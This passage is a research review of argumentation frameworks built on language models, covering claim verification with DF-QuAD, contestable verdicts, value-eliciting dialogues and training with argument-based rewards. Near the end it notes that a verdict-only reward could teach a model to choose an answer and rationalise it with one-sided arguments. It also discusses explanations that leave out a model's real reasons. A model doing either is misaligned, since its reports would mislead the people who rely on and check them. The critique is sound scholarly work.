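Taking base scores from each person's ranking would make it harder to exaggerate everything at once, because a user cannot rank every reason first. But a score of 0.8 would still show only that a reason is near the top of someone's list, and one person may care far less about their top reason than another person does about theirs. In an earlier workshop paper, Civit, Stower and colleagues (2024) write that whose preferences a robot follows could affect how the people in a group get on.

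## Language models that supply and weigh the arguments

The feeding robot can weigh only the arguments its designers wrote, and Gao and Toni's soccer rules don't apply to any other game. A language model can write arguments about almost any subject and rate how strong each one is. Several research groups now use language models to build the graph, and use argumentation theory only for the last step, computing what follows from the graph. This saves designers a lot of work, but it means no person has checked whether the arguments are true or the attacks make sense.

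### From a claim to a verdict

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built and tested a system of this kind, which judges whether a claim is true. It works in three steps:

1. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it then writes an argument for and against each of those two.
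2. A second prompt asks the model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that each argument makes a compelling case. The answers become the base scores.
3. A gradual semantics, usually DF-QuAD, computes the claim's final strength. The system answers "true" if the strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

The claim needs a base score too. One version always uses 0.5, so that only the arguments matter, and another uses the model's confidence in the claim. Neither version represents anyone's preferences.

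In Freedman and colleagues' opening example, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. When prompted directly, the model classified this as false. The argument for the claim, that Kepler's works were once controversial, scored 0.85, and the argument against it scored 0.70. The claim's final strength was 0.75, so the system classified it as true.

A claim that ends at 0.75 with these two arguments must have started at about 0.71 under the DF-QuAD formula. The model's starting score therefore already favoured "true", and the arguments raised it by only 0.04. The verdict would have reversed only if the argument against had scored about 0.29 higher than the argument for.

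### What the arguments add to accuracy

Freedman and colleagues tested the system on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. They compared it with asking the model directly, asking for its confidence in the claim, and *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. These are the average accuracies of the seven language models they ran on all three sets, in percent:

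| | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72 | 66 | 60 |
| Confidence in the claim | 72 | 65 | 59 |
| Chain of thought | 74 | 68 | 62 |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 67 | 60 | 55 |
| The same, two layers | 67 | 61 | 56 |
| Arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence | 74 | 66 | 58 |
| The same, two layers | 73 | 65 | 58 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as chain of thought and is easier to explain. That seems fair for the versions that start from the model's confidence in the claim. But those versions also do about as well as the confidence alone, averaging 66.0% accuracy with one layer of arguments compared with 65.7% without any. When the claim starts at 0.5, so that the result depends only on the arguments, the average falls to 60.4%. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the model's confidence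 in the claim, which the arguments don't explain.

Newer models have produced broadly similar results. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested the method on six sets of debates, where the task was to predict outcomes such as which side won. The method was right 65.7% of the time with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two, while the same language model was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly.

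Han and colleagues suspected that the arguments should follow what the speakers had said. In their method, the model argues from each speaker's point of view, and a second model, built to choose between fixed answers, gives the claim its starting score. This method reached 78.4% accuracy, but the second model alone reached 77.0%. Starting the claim at 0.5 instead made the method less accurate.

### Contesting a verdict

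The better case for these systems is that people can *contest* them, meaning they can dispute a particular step and see the result change. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. The argument contained a fallacy, so the user lowered its score to 0.5, and the verdict changed to "true".

Suppose the claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter of strength 0.7. If the attacker has strength 0.9, the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.4. If the attacker has strength 0.5, the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.6. A user can also add an argument, such as an objection to the attacker, which would weaken the attacker and so strengthen the claim.

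Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side cannot weaken the claim, and raising the score of one on the other side cannot strengthen it. Under DF-QuAD, however, changing a score may have no effect. For example, lowering one attacker's score makes no difference if the claim has another attacker with strength 1. Quadratic energy avoids this and was only slightly less accurate in their tests.

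The guarantee covers only the direction in which the verdict moves, so a user who wrongly marks down a sound argument makes the verdict worse just as reliably. The correction also applies only to that graph. The model samples its arguments at random, so it may produce the same fallacy, or an entirely different graph, the next time someone asks.

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) is a position paper with no new system or experiment. It distinguishes between contesting one output, the reasoning behind it, and the whole model. In its example, a bank refuses loans to anyone without continuous employment, and its rules treat any career break as a gap. An applicant who took parental leave could object to the refusal or to the rule that produced it. A regulator could object to the rule for everyone.

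Leofante and colleagues argue that for any of this to work, the system has to explain itself, so that the person has grounds for the objection, and exchange messages with the person. It also has to be able to correct the problem, which in the loan case means adding an exception to the rule. Editing a single graph would help only one applicant, because the rule would stay the same for the next. Leofante and colleagues think argumentation suits all four tasks, but say that combining the existing pieces into a complete system will take considerable engineering.

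### Errors that pass through the calculation

Contesting depends on somebody noticing the mistake. The calculation itself cannot reveal one, because it takes the arguments, attacks and scores as given.

The argument against the claim about Kepler begins with the model's lack of access to precise historical records. That is a reason to be unsure, not evidence that Spain never banned the books, yet the argument counted as an attack with a strength of 0.70. Any response the model generates when prompted for an attacking argument is treated as an attack, unless it is a refusal. The scoring prompt covers the argument's validity, its relevance and how well it refutes the claim, but the model itself assigns the score, and here it gave a weak objection a high one.

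The scores are also sensitive to the choice of prompts. Freedman and colleagues tried three prompts for writing arguments and three for scoring them. For the version that starts from the model's confidence, average accuracy ranged from 59.1% to 67.5% depending on the combination, a far larger difference than adding the arguments made.

Even a graph full of true arguments may not show why the model favours the answer. Freedman and colleagues call the explanation faithful because the verdict follows from the graph, and in that sense it is. But a neural network produced the scores, for reasons the graph doesn't contain. A model that would judge a claim true without the graph may give higher scores to the arguments for it. One could test this by adding a misleading hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert thinks the claim is true. If the scores moved towards the hint and no argument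 mentioned it, the graph would omit the real cause of the change.

### Proposals for including a person's values

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people and language models build the argument graph together. The person would set the goals and "value axioms", and the model would connect claims to evidence. Each argument would point to the text it came from, so that people could check it. This is also a position paper without a built system, and it does not specify how a value axiom would change an attack or a score.

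Its main example is medical. A system recommends drug X because the patient's symptoms match condition Y and X treats Y effectively. The physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, a reason not to take X. Vasileiou and colleagues represent this as an attack on "X treats Y effectively", and the system may then recommend avoiding X.

The new recommendation is sensible, but the contraindication should attack the recommendation to use X, not the statement that X is effective against Y. X may treat Y well and still be dangerous for this patient. If the contraindication defeats the statement about effectiveness, the system rejects a medical fact, along with any other conclusion that depends on it. If experts can misplace an attack in a three-argument example, a language model could easily do so in a large graph, where the mistake would be much harder to spot.

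Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that errors can build up when a model performs several of these tasks in a row, and that its arguments may match a profession's style but break the profession's rules. They also ask whether checking the arguments would take people longer than making the decision alone.

*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024), another position paper, proposes that the system learn values by asking about them. In its example, an assistant offers its user a beach holiday in Dubai or Miami. The user prefers Miami and, when the assistant asks why, cites an Amnesty International report of unethical labour practices in Dubai. The assistant books Miami and can use the reason in later decisions. Without the reason, it might have mistaken the choice for a liking for Florida.

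Most research on argumentative dialogue concerns persuasion, in which each side tries to win. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues instead want *inquiry*, in which both sides help build arguments and may attack their own. To find useful questions, their system would recognise the argumentation scheme a person is using and draw on its *critical questions*, a standard list of ways arguments of that type can fail. For an argument that an action promotes some value, one critical question is whether the action also harms another value.

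A second dialogue shows that the system could also question how a user ranks competing rights. A user wants to ban abortion because everyone has a right to life. The system raises a woman's right to choose, and the user answers that the right to life takes precedence. When the system asks why, the user's conclusion loses its accepted status until they give an argument for the ranking, as in Modgil's frameworks, where preferences are themselves open to attack.

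This rule is debatable. Bench-Capon's audiences may rank values however they like, and someone may have no further reason for putting life first. Treating their conclusion as unsupported because of this would favour people who are good at arguing. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say the system should explore ethical positions with people rather than push them towards one, but a long series of "why?" questions could have the same effect as persuasion.

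At the time of the paper, language models could classify arguments by scheme, but they confused similar schemes and had trouble identifying which critical question an argument answered.

Han and colleagues built and tested a system that checks factual claims against retrieved documents. A language model finds pairs of documents that contradict each other, and a second model scores each document's credibility. The system uses these scores as its preference order, rather than a user's preferences, so the more credible document in each pair attacks the other. It then computes the grounded extension and passes only the accepted documents to a language model. In all six settings tested, this gave better answers than passing every document.

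Oddly, two contradictory documents with the same score do not attack each other, so the system can accept both. If they did attack each other, both would be left undecided unless another document resolved the conflict.

### Do models' arguments survive questioning?

The critical questions can also serve as a test of the models. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, report an experiment with nine language models and 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly right answer. It had four stages:

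1. Each model gave a verdict. The researchers separated the reasoning it produced beforehand from the justification it gave the reader.
2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the argumentation scheme in each text and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The original model answered the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored the answers on whether the claims were reasonable, relevant and sufficient. People settled disagreements about whether an answer had failed.

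The judges recorded at least one failure in 18.2% of the scored defences, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two-thirds of these. Failure rates ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5.4 to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models rarely contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument (2.1%). In the low-scoring defences, models mostly hedged, and Henselmans and colleagues admit that their scoring cannot distinguish evasive qualifications from justified ones.

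Models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their justification, by at most 0.04 on any 0-to-1 measure. Part of this gap may come from the set-up, since models saw both texts when defending their reasoning but only one when defending their justification. For two models, the "reasoning" was a summary written by the provider.

The reasoning and the justification used different schemes on about 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. This is the most important result for argument graphs. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, so a graph built from a model's public answer could exaggerate the role of consequences in the model's reasoning.

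Some of these differences may be classification errors, because a single model did all the classifying and several of the schemes are similar, such as "argumentation from values" and "value-based practical reasoning". The experiment also does not show that either text caused the verdict, since a model could defend an argument well and still have reached its answer in some other way.

### Argumentation as a training signal

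Training might help if off-the-shelf models write and score arguments poorly. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) trained models to do both, using claims labelled true, false or uncertain. Every claim starts with a strength of 0.5, and the system answers "uncertain" if the final strength lies between two thresholds.

One model learns to score the arguments. DF-QuAD is differentiable, so training can trace an error in the claim's strength back to the scores that caused it and adjust them. Another model is trained by reinforcement learning to write the arguments. It writes several sets for the same claim, and each set receives up to 100 points depending on the strength it gives the claim. If the claim is true and the threshold for "true" is 0.6, a set that brings the claim to 0.6 or more receives 100 points, and one that brings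 it to 0.3 receives 0.

On two datasets, the trained system beat earlier argumentative methods and was competitive with models that answer directly. But the reward depends only on the verdict, so a false argument is rewarded as much as a true one if it shifts the verdict equally far in the right direction. The model could learn to choose an answer first and then rationalise it by writing strong arguments for that side and weak ones for the other, and the verdict would still follow from the graph.

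This system learns from labels about facts, not from anyone's preferences. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put an argumentation framework inside a reward model or used one to tune a language model to human preferences. Freedman and colleagues name only two earlier uses of argumentation in reinforcement learning: Gao and Toni's soccer players and Ward and colleagues' maze.

The closest work on moral questions is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026). In this study, a small language model wrote eight answers to each of a set of moral dilemmas taken from novels. The same model then compared every pair of answers and judged which was better argued, and these judgements became the reward. The study did not use an argumentation framework, so it had no attacks between arguments and no rule for which to accept.

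After training, the model changed its verdict less often when the researchers reversed the order of the options (6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%). Other measures of its judgement barely changed or got worse. It sided with whoever was telling the story almost as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%), accepted a user's framing more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and identified the moral of a fable less often (53.4%, down from 56.5%).

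De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a logic program to confirm that the two duties in each dilemma conflicted. The program treats every duty as absolute, so it cannot represent one duty outweighing another, which value-based frameworks are designed to do. The language model therefore resolved every conflict by its own assessment of which answer sounded better.

Freedman and colleagues' training method could use a person's ranking of arguments through an optional penalty, which applies whenever a higher-ranked argument doesn't outscore a lower-ranked one by a set margin. If the margin is 0.1, scores of 0.60 for the higher-ranked argument and 0.55 for the lower-ranked one incur a penalty of 0.05. The rest of the training still needs a correct verdict for every example, and for a question like how fast to feed someone, only the person being fed can supply that verdict.
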